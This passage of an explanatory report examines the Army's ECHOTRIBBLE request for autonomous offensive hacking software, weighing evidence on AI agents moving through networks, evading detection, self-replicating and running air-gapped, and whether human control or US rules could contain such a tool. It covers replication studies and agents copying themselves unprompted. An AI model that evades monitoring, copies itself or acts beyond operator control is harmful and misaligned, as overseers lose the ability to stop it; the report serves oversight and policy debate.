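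Pearl also treats the public papers as evidence that the program is "not some top-secret DARPA initiative". An office trying to hide a weapon would be unlikely to put its slides online and invite Amazon to the presentation.

Part of the request may also be less new than it sounds. MadRobot compares the July notice to a description of "advanced malware, with optional AI built in". The listed features include running only in a computer's memory without saving a file, running under a disguised name, and going quiet for random periods. Hackers have used all of these for years without AI. The winning company could meet a good part of the notice by packaging known techniques with a small language model, without creating the weapon the critics have in mind.

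Pearl still thinks the program could do harm. He thinks the "rogue agents" of the past summer were more like complicated systems going wrong unpredictably than killer robots from a film, and he finds such failures "pretty scary too". His article ends with Krueger's warning.

### Where they part

Someone could hold all three views at once, believing that the Army needs fast autonomous software, that the software would be dangerous, and that nobody has built it yet. The disagreements are over more specific questions.

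One question is what already exists. Pearl sees proposals, while Biddle sees a platform under development, and a warning about the software is more urgent if a prototype is close. Another question is what AI can do. The military case depends on agents that can find their way through an unfamiliar network and choose sensibly when they get there. Anderson seems ready to accept that AI can navigate the network, but Marcellino doubts that current public AI can make sensible choices there.

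People also differ about who would be in control. Novotny says a human will always be in the loop, while the request requires the tool to run with minimal human oversight. These may be compatible, depending on what the human has to approve. But human approval does not ensure that anyone can contain the software. A soldier may approve an attack on the right target and still be unable to stop a copy that has reached the water utility. Novotny relies on targeting rules and testing to contain it, and Marcellino relies on scaffolding, but Krueger does not expect current AI to respect such limits reliably.

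The last question is how secret the program is, since the slides are public but Pearl can't point to a public copy of the question-and-answer paper.

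## How far the contracting had gone and whether a tool exists

ARCYBER had chosen a company's bid by the time the first articles about ECHOTRIBBLE appeared. But no public source reports a signed contract, and nothing published by early December 2026 shows that the program has produced a working tool. Nearly everything outsiders know about the program's progress comes from the website of CFIC, the nonprofit that gathers the proposals. Stanciuc gives the fullest account of what CFIC has posted.

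### From 24 June to 13 October

The event in Augusta on 24 June drew 43 people from 29 organizations, some of which were not potential sellers. The attendee list includes Amazon Web Services and Dakota State University, but also the Army's C5ISR Center, which researches communications, computing and surveillance equipment, and the Air Force's 305th Cyberspace Operations Squadron. The squadron may have come to see whether it could use such a tool, but it is very unlikely to have bid to build one.

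Companies then submitted 65 white papers, more than two for each of the 29 organizations in Augusta. Either many bidders joined later, perhaps after seeing the July notice, or some companies sent several papers. Industry was clearly interested, but the number of papers doesn't show how many of the companies could build the software.

Five bidders, or one in 13, presented to an assessment team at an online event from 6 to 8 October. The team chose one bid on the last day. CFIC says that all the companies learned their results on 13 October and that a statement of work and a contract will follow.

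Neither CFIC nor anyone else has named the company. The Intercept's article doesn't identify the vendor or give the contract's value, as Bot Mutiny points out. The public therefore can't tell whether the Army chose a large defense contractor, an AI company or a small firm that has never sold to the military, or how much it expects to spend.

The process looks routine for this office. ArCTIC and CFIC ran one other event in 2026, "AI Effects at the Edge". The Army published the notice for that event on 6 April, took submissions until 27 May and planned the assessment for June, according to Intelligence Community News. ECHOTRIBBLE followed the same sequence, with written proposals and then an assessment event.

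### What each step commits the Army to

On 8 October, ARCYBER was in much the same position as a family that has picked one of five kitchen designs but has not yet signed anything with the builder and has no new kitchen. The table shows what each step would normally oblige the Army to do. The terms for ECHOTRIBBLE are not public, so the last column is based on how this kind of purchase usually works.

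| Step | Date | What the Army owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Event in Augusta | 24 June | Nothing |
| White papers | By early October | Nothing |
| Presentations | 6 to 8 October | Nothing |
| Choice of one bid | 8 October | Normally nothing binding, though officials intend to negotiate with that company |
| Statement of work | To follow | Nothing until it becomes part of a contract |
| Contract | To follow | Payment for the work that both sides have agreed |
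| Prototype | Around 23 November in the June slides | Whatever the contract promises on delivery, but no duty to buy more |
| Production contract | No date given | Payment for a version that soldiers can use |

The statement of work lists what the company must deliver and by when. Unlike the bid or the Army's earlier papers, it has to specify something the company will accept responsibility for. While negotiating it, the Army might drop the iPad, ask for a tool that works only on Windows at first, or add limits on copying that the earlier documents lack. If the statement becomes public, it will be a better guide to the software than anything reporters have quoted so far.

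The talks could also fail, for example over price or who owns the code. The Army could then try one of the other four companies that presented, or buy from nobody, as the 2025 help-desk call allowed.

Even a contract would only start work on a prototype, and many military prototypes go no further. Katie Sutton, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy, complained in June 2026 that companies' prototypes had for too long "withered in the so-called valley of death", according to Alliance for Fort Gordon's *Cyber Innovation Warfare center will pair industry side-by-side with operators* (2026). The valley of death is the gap between a working prototype and a product that soldiers use. Sutton was speaking about a new US Cyber Command center that will put people from industry next to the operators who would use their products. The center might help a project like ECHOTRIBBLE get past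 the prototype stage, but nobody has reported a connection between the two.

### The "whitepaper phase"

News reports differed on how far the Army had come. Late on 19 October, Pearl wrote in Gizmodo that the tool was "still in the whitepaper phase". The next day, Stanciuc reported in The Next Web that the Army had picked a bid.

The choice was made 11 days before Pearl's article appeared, so it was not a new development between the two articles. Both writers used CFIC's page about the October event. Pearl reported from it that there were 65 white papers and that five would become presentations, but he did not mention the choice. He may have overlooked it, or CFIC may have added it to the page after he looked.

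Stanciuc's account is more reliable because it dates each step, including the day the companies heard the result. The white-paper phase had ended by 6 October, when the presentations began. Pearl's description was about two weeks out of date.

His doubt that the Army had any AI hacking tools to show for the project is still reasonable after the correction, because choosing a bid does not produce a tool. Biddle's statement that ARCYBER "is developing a platform" is also defensible if developing includes looking for a supplier. It would mislead readers who took it to mean that programmers were already working under an ECHOTRIBBLE contract, since there is no evidence of that.

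### The date in the slides

The most concrete sign that a tool might be close is the prototype's planned delivery date in the June slides, which Stanciuc reports as around 23 November, about six months after work starts. The subheading of her article mentions only a prototype "by late November", which on 20 October sounded a month away.

The delivery date of 23 November does not match the six months. Six months earlier is 23 May, a month before the event where the Army showed the slides. No company could have started work then, because the Army had not yet asked for white papers. The six months may run from the start of ArCTIC's own planning, come from a timetable in an earlier draft, or be a loose count from the event, which was five months before the delivery date.

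The Army can no longer keep both the delivery date and the six-month period. If it kept the date, the company had 46 days from its selection to agree on a statement of work, sign a contract and deliver the prototype. If it kept the six months, the prototype would be due on 8 April 2027 even if work had begun on the day of selection. Work almost certainly began later, because the companies heard nothing until 13 October and there was still no contract on 20 October. If the contract were signed on 1 December, delivery would be due at the beginning of June.

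The longer schedule is much more plausible. The slides set the November date before anyone had written a proposal, and the Army probably chose six months as a rough guess at how long the work would take. The selection took until October, but that is no reason to expect the work to take less time.

A delivery in November was still possible if the company already had most of the software. ArCTIC prefers to start from existing products, and for "AI Effects at the Edge" it asked for an AI model on a commercial platform. Many features in the July notice are familiar hacking techniques that a specialist firm might have had ready. The winner could have signed quickly and delivered a slightly modified version of its existing product as a first prototype. That version would probably have met only part of the request, but the Army could still have called it ECHOTRIBBLE.

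If the winning company showed working software in October, a tool of some kind existed before the contract. It would be the company's own product, and the Army would not yet have tested it, paid for it or adapted it to its missions. No report describes what the five companies presented, so they may have shown anything from a working program to a set of slides.

### Since 20 October

The date in the slides has passed with no public sign of a delivery. News searches up to early December found only the first round of articles, from around 19 and 20 October. The searches did not find the company's name, a contract announcement, an Army reply to The Intercept's questions or any questions from members of Congress.

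Contract records might contain more than the news does, although they can be hard to interpret. HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts, lists ArCTIC's other event as a "Special Notice" on its page *AI Effects at the Edge Assessment Event*. Such a notice advertises an opportunity to companies but does not show that the Army bought anything, so the equivalent page for ECHOTRIBBLE would confirm only that the Army had asked for proposals.

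A record of an actual award would be more useful, but an ordinary web search could easily miss one, since such searches do not even find the July SAM.gov notice that MadRobot quotes. Someone would have to search the government's award databases directly, and no reporter has described doing so.

The ECHOTRIBBLE award might also be hard to recognize in federal records. CFIC's partnership with ARCYBER uses an "other transaction" agreement, according to the Georgia Cyber Innovation & Training Center. If the Army pays for ECHOTRIBBLE through that agreement, the records might show only a payment to a nonprofit in Georgia, without the company's name or the code name.

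### What would show that a tool exists

A contract with a named company would show that somebody was being paid to build ECHOTRIBBLE. Only later evidence, such as a delivery, a test or a statement from an official who had seen it work, would show that the tool existed. A production contract awarded without a new competition would be especially informative, because it would imply that officials were satisfied with the prototype even if they didn't say how well it worked.

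A security company or a foreign government might also find a copy on one of its machines. That would prove that some tool existed, but the finder would still have to connect it with this program. The Army asked for software that deletes itself and changes its behavior under examination, so a successful product would leave investigators little evidence. Its code also might not contain the word ECHOTRIBBLE.

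The existence of other AI agents at ARCYBER doesn't show whether an ECHOTRIBBLE tool exists. On 12 October, DefenseScoop reported on Task Force Lexington's plans for a team of agents. That group has been working on network defense, and nobody has reported that it contributed to ECHOTRIBBLE. A headline about "Army AI agents" could easily refer to its work rather than ECHOTRIBBLE.

In August, before ARCYBER chose the bid, Eubank said that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that was already attacking targets on its own judgment. But he was talking about agents that hunt for intruders in the Defense Department's own network, and he would not necessarily reveal an offensive tool in public. His statement is also consistent with a prototype that the Army had tested only in a laboratory.

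The lack of news since October is even weaker evidence. The Army says little about its offensive hacking even when it goes well, and a contract may forbid the company to talk. Members of Congress worried about the program can ask about it in closed hearings. The public would probably have heard nothing by early December whether a prototype had arrived on 23 November, the company was still writing its first lines of code, or the talks had collapsed in October.

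The schedule is a better reason to doubt that the Army has the tool. On 20 October, the Army had still not announced a contract for software that it expected to take about six months. Unless the winner had a nearly finished product, ECHOTRIBBLE was probably still under negotiation or in development in early December. But by the summer of 2027, those six months could easily have passed, and the Army might have a prototype without having announced anything more.

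## How much of the request AI agents can already carry out

AI agents can already do some of what the Army asked for. In tests the British government published in December 2026, agents worked their way through a well-protected company network without human help in every run they completed. There is much less evidence that agents can stay hidden, copy themselves onto other machines or work without an outside connection, and the Army wants one program that can do all of this.

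### Moving through a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking skills of AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself, planning many steps and recovering when one fails. The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

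AISI tested three OpenAI models on the range. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest, solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. Its fastest run, the "five hours" in the headlines, cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

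The model may still fail sometimes, even though it succeeded in all 12 runs. With a true success rate of 78%, it would succeed 12 out of 12 times about one time in 20. All the runs also used the same network, so they are better evidence of how reliably the model can repeat the attack than of how it would do on other networks.

Still, progress has been fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI found that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. GPT-5.6 Sol later came close to completing the same range, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it never solved Zero Energy. The Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which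 AISI had not seen before on its ranges. An Army agent would need the same ability on a network its makers had never seen.

Several conditions made the test easier than a military operation. One was a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the models can break in from outside. The error matters less for ECHOTRIBBLE, because the Army's example starts with the software already on a laptop.

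The lack of human defenders is a bigger problem. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching and responding. The Army, however, wants a tool for "contested" networks, where a defender who noticed the intrusion three hours into a 15-hour run could disconnect the machine. Thesis9 points out that the test therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage. The range also had no cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most corporate networks.

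AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI offers approved security users a version that refuses fewer requests, but it still monitors their use. The Army would need a similar arrangement or a model without these safeguards, and it might not want a company to see its operations through monitoring.

Irregular, an AI security company, also found a large improvement in its tests, but with more failures. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on attacks the model had to carry out from start to finish, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time at the easy level, 30% at medium and 39% at hard, and it solved none in the top "Elite" class. An agent that does very well against one simulated company may still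 fail to find unknown flaws in a real device.

### Attacks on real organizations

Criminals and government hackers already use agents outside the laboratory. On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", packages in which a language model directs agents that automate stages of an attack. The alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), lists five of them, including ARTEX and Cairn. (It calls the agents "super intelligence (SI) agents", but this is the current administration's term for AI and does not refer to anything more advanced.)

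CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had hit. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in Britain since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributes much of the rise to publicly available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

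These incidents are better evidence than a simulation would be that agents can function on messy, real networks. But both agencies say the agents use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, only faster and against more organizations. CISA also writes that the frameworks automate "stages" of an attack, so people may still choose the victims and take over when an agent gets stuck. The alert is therefore weak evidence that an agent could complete a whole mission alone.

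The frameworks also serve a different purpose from ECHOTRIBBLE's. A criminal gang that attacks a thousand companies can accept failure at 950 of them. The Army may have one target, such as an air-defense server that must be disabled before aircraft arrive, and success elsewhere wouldn't make up for failing there.

### Staying hidden

Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that today's frameworks "trade stealth for speed". They can go from initial access to stolen data in minutes, but they are noisy. CISA tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.

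Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, wrote on his blog that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system "can still take an hour", as Zorz reports. An agent that needs only ten minutes may therefore not have to hide. But the Army asked for quiet signals, ways to avoid detection and cleanup afterwards, so it apparently wants software that could stay longer without anyone noticing.

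Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on 22 self-contained tasks in three areas, including evasion. The model solved 20 of them at least once, but that total doesn't show how well it did at evasion.

AISI's ranges are also a poor test of stealth. AISI wrote in an earlier description that the ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model had little reason to avoid them. A developer who rewarded stealth might get a stealthier agent from the same model.

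### Making copies

A program does not need AI to copy itself. Worms have done it since the 1980s, using code that programmers finished in advance. When AI researchers study "replication", they usually mean an agent's ability to set up another working copy of the whole AI system, including its model, and keep it running. This is harder, and ECHOTRIBBLE would need it only if every copy had to carry a model.

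The evidence on the harder kind conflicts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, weighs two studies from 2025. Pan and colleagues ran a few complete copying scenarios and reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. Black and colleagues divided replication into 86 smaller tasks in 20 groups, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files. The best of their five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten tries in 15 of the groups, but the models had trouble setting up copies that would keep running.

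The review rates Pan and colleagues' result as making replication "weakly plausible" and Black and colleagues' as making it "weakly implausible". Neither study showed an agent replicating for a sustained period without human help while obtaining resources and avoiding detection. Both studies are also old by AI standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and a model that can solve Zero Energy would very likely do better on many of the same tasks. Zero Energy did not measure copying, so its results cannot show whether agents can replicate.

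Other researchers have tested whether agents copy themselves without being told to. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the agents had to keep a service running under pressures such as heavy load, with no mention of copying in their instructions. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a similar test that follows an agent from analyzing its task to checking whether the new copy has solved the problem.

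Both tests used Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on groups of servers, where copying a program is routine. The agents already had access to the servers, so they did not need to break in. The tests are therefore more relevant to whether an agent would respect limits on copying than to whether it could get onto an adversary's iPad. Ability is the more basic issue for ECHOTRIBBLE, because the Army would be telling the software to copy itself.

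None of these studies tested the tailored copies described in the Army's slides. An agent that wrote such a copy during an operation would have to produce working code for a device it had just found, get it onto the device and start it without raising an alarm.

### Acting without an operator

Agents on AISI's range chose their own steps, but in a test that people had set up and were recording. The closest public example in actual malware is CLOSEDQUORUM, which Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, described in September. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) calls it the first publicly documented Windows implant of its kind that Talos knows of. An implant is a program that an intruder leaves on a computer.

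CLOSEDQUORUM is an implant built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. To choose its next action, it queries up to four commercial language models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini). Each model votes for an action, and the implant carries out the one with the most votes. An ordinary implant waits for commands from its operator, but once CLOSEDQUORUM is on a machine, it needs neither further commands from a person nor a command server that belongs to the attacker.

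The models choose from a limited set of actions, which is much easier than planning an attack from scratch. Voting may also help when one model gives a bad answer, although all four could make the same mistake. An Army contractor could use a similar design to restrict an agent to actions that people had approved and tested, but the agent could still pick the wrong machine.

Talos researchers examined CLOSEDQUORUM's code and confirmed how the program would make decisions, but they did not see the whole system work. The public version had placeholders instead of access keys for the AI services. They also have not confirmed that anyone has used it in an attack. Evidence in the program linked its developer to posts on criminal forums, so it was probably more than a research exercise. CLOSEDQUORUM shows that somebody has built a command system designed to run without an operator, but its success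 rate is unknown.

The program also depends on the internet. If a defender blocked its connections to the four AI services, the program would lose the models that make its decisions. The services could also cancel the attacker's accounts. A military version could use a private server instead, but it would still need a connection to that server.

### A capable model or a hidden one

This dependence points to a conflict within the Army's request. Software that relies on a large model in a data center has to send out what it finds on the target's network and wait for an answer. Defenders can notice that traffic, and software on an air-gapped system cannot send it at all.

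AISI turned off internet access in the Zero Energy tests, so the agents could not look things up online. But OpenAI's model was presumably still running on powerful computers outside the simulated network, so the tests did not cover air-gapped software. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent in a disconnected power station would have to bring its model along or find a computer there that could run one.

A model's size depends mostly on how many parameters it has, which are the numbers set during training. Developers can compress each parameter to 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. A model with 7 billion parameters then takes up 28 billion bits, or 3.5 gigabytes. A model with 1 trillion parameters, about the size of some of the largest open models, takes up 500 gigabytes. The table also shows how long each would take to send over a discreet connection of 1 megabit per second.

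| Parameters | Size at 4 bits each | Time to send at 1 megabit per second | Computer that could hold it in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 gigabytes | 1 hour 7 minutes | Almost any modern PC |
| 7 billion | 3.5 gigabytes | 7 hours 47 minutes | An ordinary office laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 gigabytes | 3 days 6 hours | A powerful workstation |
| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | A large server, or several |

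These sizes are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. CLOSEDQUORUM is only 16.4 megabytes because its models are elsewhere. Adding a 7-billion-parameter model would make it more than 200 times as large. A spy could avoid the slow transfer by carrying the model in on a USB stick, but it would still have to run on whatever computers were in the building.

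Speed is another problem. Some of AISI's earlier range tests allowed a model 100 million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. A laptop that handled 100 tokens a second would need more than 11 days to process that many. The strain on the laptop could also reveal the software.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, solve only part of this. The Decoder reports that on The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, an open model might match GPT-6.2 Astra around June 2027, but AISI has warned against assuming that open models will repeat the latest jumps. A model of that quality may also be far too large for a laptop, and the results on AISI's ranges don't show that a 7-billion-parameter model could get through a hardened network.

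A contractor could build the software without putting a large model in it. The software could look for a powerful machine inside the target's network and, if it found one, run a medium-sized model there. Or the Army could use a large model beforehand to study what it knew about the network and write detailed rules for a small program to follow. That program would be easier to hide but worse at handling surprises.

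### Function by function

In the table, "shown" means someone has used an agent to perform the function in a real attack. Software without AI already performs several of the functions.

| Function | Status for AI agents | Evidence and main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through a network | Shown | Agents solved Zero Energy and helped in the attacks that CISA handled. The test had no human defenders, and people may have assisted in the real attacks. |
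| Choosing actions without an operator | Shown only in tests for a whole attack | The Astra models needed no help on the range. Talos never saw CLOSEDQUORUM run in full. |
| Staying hidden | Not clearly shown in these tests and incidents | Irregular's tasks included evasion, but the overall result doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra did on that part. The frameworks now in use are noisy. |
| Copying the program | Old technique without AI | Worms already do this. None of the tests covered tailored copies for several kinds of device. |
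| Copying the program and its model | Shown only in tests, with conflicting results | Two 2025 studies disagree, and neither shows sustained replication without human help. |
| Neutralizing a target | Not shown publicly in these tests and incidents | AISI did not test whether the models could cause damage. CISA's advice suggests that attackers' agents disable security tools, which is a much smaller task. |
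| Working in an air-gapped system | Not shown publicly in these tests and incidents | CLOSEDQUORUM needs the internet, and Zero Energy did not require the model to run inside the network. |
| Deleting itself | Not shown publicly in these tests and incidents | Ordinary malware can do this, but none of the tests required an agent to remove all its copies. |

The last three may not be the hardest to build. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm followed fixed rules to operate inside an air-gapped Iranian nuclear site, recognize its target centrifuges and damage them. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the site to write those rules. The Army seems to want AI to replace some of that knowledge, so that the software could do a similar job on an unfamiliar network.

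A prototype that keeps a connection to a powerful model looks feasible with the AI of late 2026, at least against a network that nobody is watching closely. A small program that follows fixed rules on an air-gapped system also looks feasible. A program that is small enough to hide, works without a connection and makes good decisions in an unfamiliar network is harder to build. If the company has to choose among these three properties, the statement of work may show which one the Army is willing to give up.

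## Human control in the request and in US rules

A soldier could control some parts of an ECHOTRIBBLE operation by setting conditions in advance, but might have little influence once the software was running. The main US policy on autonomous weapons would not require more control, because it excludes cyber capabilities. The law of war and some other rules do apply, but they mostly bind the people who approve an attack, and it is less clear how they apply to the route the software takes.

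### Four decisions

An attack of this kind involves at least four decisions: whether to launch the software, what to target, what to do to the target and when to stop. The Army's phrase "minimal human oversight" does not distinguish between them. An operator could use the "predefined triggers" to make part of each decision in advance, but this works much better for some decisions than for others.

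Suppose a commander wants to ground the aircraft at an enemy air base for one night. A server at the base schedules the fuel trucks, and the plan is for ECHOTRIBBLE to find it and disable it from midnight until six.

| Decision | What triggers can settle in advance | What they leave to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Launching | The first machine, the start time and the conditions for making copies | Whether a device it has just found meets those conditions |
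| Choosing the target | A description of the fuel server | Whether a particular machine fits the description |
| Approving the effect | Disabling the server for six hours instead of deleting its programs | Whether something has changed that would make the attack wrong |
| Stopping | An end time and some reasons to give up | Whether an event that nobody foresaw is a reason to stop |

Somebody has to put the software on the first laptop, and the commander would approve that launch. The program then copies itself and starts again on every machine it reaches, and the software would decide on those later launches under the commander's rules.

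Whether the commander or the software chooses the target depends on how narrowly the target is described. The commander has chosen it if the description includes the server's name and network address, but the software makes much of the choice if the description covers any computer that schedules fuel.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon draws a similar line for physical weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select its own. The Pentagon's examples of a group are fairly narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the formation scatters before the drones sent to attack it arrive, it is unclear, according to the article, whether they may hunt for the tanks one by one. The same problem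 would arise if the air base moved its scheduling program to another server after the launch. The commander might want the software to follow the program, but never selected the second server, which might also do other jobs.

The effect is harder to approve in advance. By the time the software arrives, the fuel server might also be scheduling heating-oil deliveries to a nearby town in January. The software could send a short message describing what it had found and wait for permission. This might work over the low-bandwidth signals the Army asked for if operators could reply, but it would not work on an air-gapped network.

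An end time is one of the more useful limits because it works without a connection to the software. But if the two countries agreed to a ceasefire at 11 p.m., the commander would need a way to reach the software within an hour, including any copies that could carry out the attack.

### Whether approval in advance is control

Soldiers cannot call back an artillery shell, but few people would say the shell is outside human control, because somebody selected the target and knew roughly where the shell would land. On this view, a precise trigger is much the same. Planning ahead may even lead to better decisions. A staff with a lawyer and a week to study the fuel server could easily judge more wisely than a tired operator with ten seconds to approve a request. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's standard for physical weapons does not require an operator to be in constant control.

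The comparison fails, though. A shell is in the air for a minute or so, while even the best agent needed hours to get through the British government's test network. A shell's path is also predictable, whereas ECHOTRIBBLE would find its own route, so the commander could not list in advance the machines it would pass through.

Advance approval therefore gives real control over what the commander knows when giving it. For a short mission on a well-studied network, that probably includes the target and the kind of damage. Approval gives much less control over the route, and that control weakens as the mission goes on.

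Cyber Command's AI chief, Reid Novotny, promised to keep a human in the loop, but that leaves open how much approval the Army would require. Axios reports that the command was testing "varying levels of human oversight", and a single approval at the start might count as one of them.

### Agents on the Army's own networks

ARCYBER describes much closer supervision for the agents it already has. DefenseScoop reports that Lt. Gen. Eubank set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with about eight to ten soldiers and civilians. They build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and ARCYBER has also used agents as "red teams" that play the attacker in tests. By August, the command had 17 agent-based elements searching the Defense Department's network every day. Each agent learns a particular work role, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale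 and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), and Eubank said humans oversee the missions.

He also said that his staff meet daily to set the agents' guardrails. They ask whether each risk is one "a human should be answering" or one that an agent can answer. In August, they answered that humans were responsible for all of it. But Eubank added "right now, today", and both that qualifier and the daily meetings suggest the answer could change.

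The Army has put more specific demands in writing for a defensive system called IRON, short for Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node. IRON belongs to Project Griffin, the Army's plan for agents that respond to attacks on its networks. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) describes the solicitation, which asked for:

- a "complete and automated audit trail" covering every action
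- confidence thresholds, which administrators can adjust, for different levels of response
- a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds
- an "undo" function that reverses commands the agents have already triggered

None of the ECHOTRIBBLE requirements that reporters quote is this specific about human control. This is probably partly because the Army owns the network IRON would defend. IRON would act through tools on the Army's machines, such as the antivirus program Microsoft Defender, so if it blocked the wrong laptop, an administrator could see the mistake and unblock it. ECHOTRIBBLE would have no friendly administrator at the air base to correct its mistakes.

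It is also much harder to require an audit trail from software that must stay hidden from the network's owner. The enemy could learn how the attack worked from a full log on the fuel server, and sending the log back to the operators could expose the operation.

These differences excuse only some of the omissions. A confidence threshold needs no outside connection, because the software could leave a server alone unless it was sufficiently sure of the match. An undo function could also work without one if the software disabled its target only temporarily. A kill switch is harder to provide without a connection.

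Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said Project Griffin's defensive agents might later respond without a human operator. He told Breaking Defense that the Army might have "a different risk appetite" if it came under a wave of cyberattacks during a conflict.

### The directive that leaves out cyber weapons

The Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The current version, from January 2023, covers their design, purchase, testing and use. It applies to "non-kinetic" force, meaning force without a physical strike, as well as to bombs and missiles. But it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", which almost certainly include ECHOTRIBBLE.

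The exception is also older than today's AI agents. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already did not cover autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) pointed out the exception when the directive's current version came out.

A weapon that the directive covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of Defense's summary. It must also have been shown to work under realistic conditions. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The directive does not require ECHOTRIBBLE to meet these standards, but the Army could choose to apply them.

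Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The think tank CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had rejected that reading before the 2023 update, noting that Pentagon policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop" and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version still uses the looser standard of human judgment. The official may have been describing military practice, but the directive does not guarantee it, least of all for cyber weapons.

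Ending the exception might change less than critics hope. "Appropriate levels" has no agreed definition, and Just Security reports that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. The Army would have to justify its approach to someone, but it could argue that well-written triggers provide an appropriate level of human judgment for software that cannot contact its operators.

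### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Searches up to early December found no published replacement, so the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or kept the new version private. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the signing, worried that a rushed update could cut testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

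The memorandum requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", and this may matter more for ECHOTRIBBLE than the update. It defines "controllable" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The public text has no exception for cyber weapons. Software inside an air-gapped air base seems to fail this requirement, since nobody outside could monitor or correct it. Officials might reply that a built-in end time is enough correction, or that no correction was "needed". The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which could deal with cyber operations separately.

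Under the same memorandum, no adversary should be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The software would therefore need a reliable way to recognize a genuine order to stop, because the air base's defenders could shut it down if they learned to imitate one.

Congress has considered more detailed requirements. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill with a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or shut it down, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A tool that reports little and deletes its traces would have difficulty meeting either requirement.

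It is unclear whether the draft would cover cyber weapons, because it would also write the directive's existing review process into law. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. It gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

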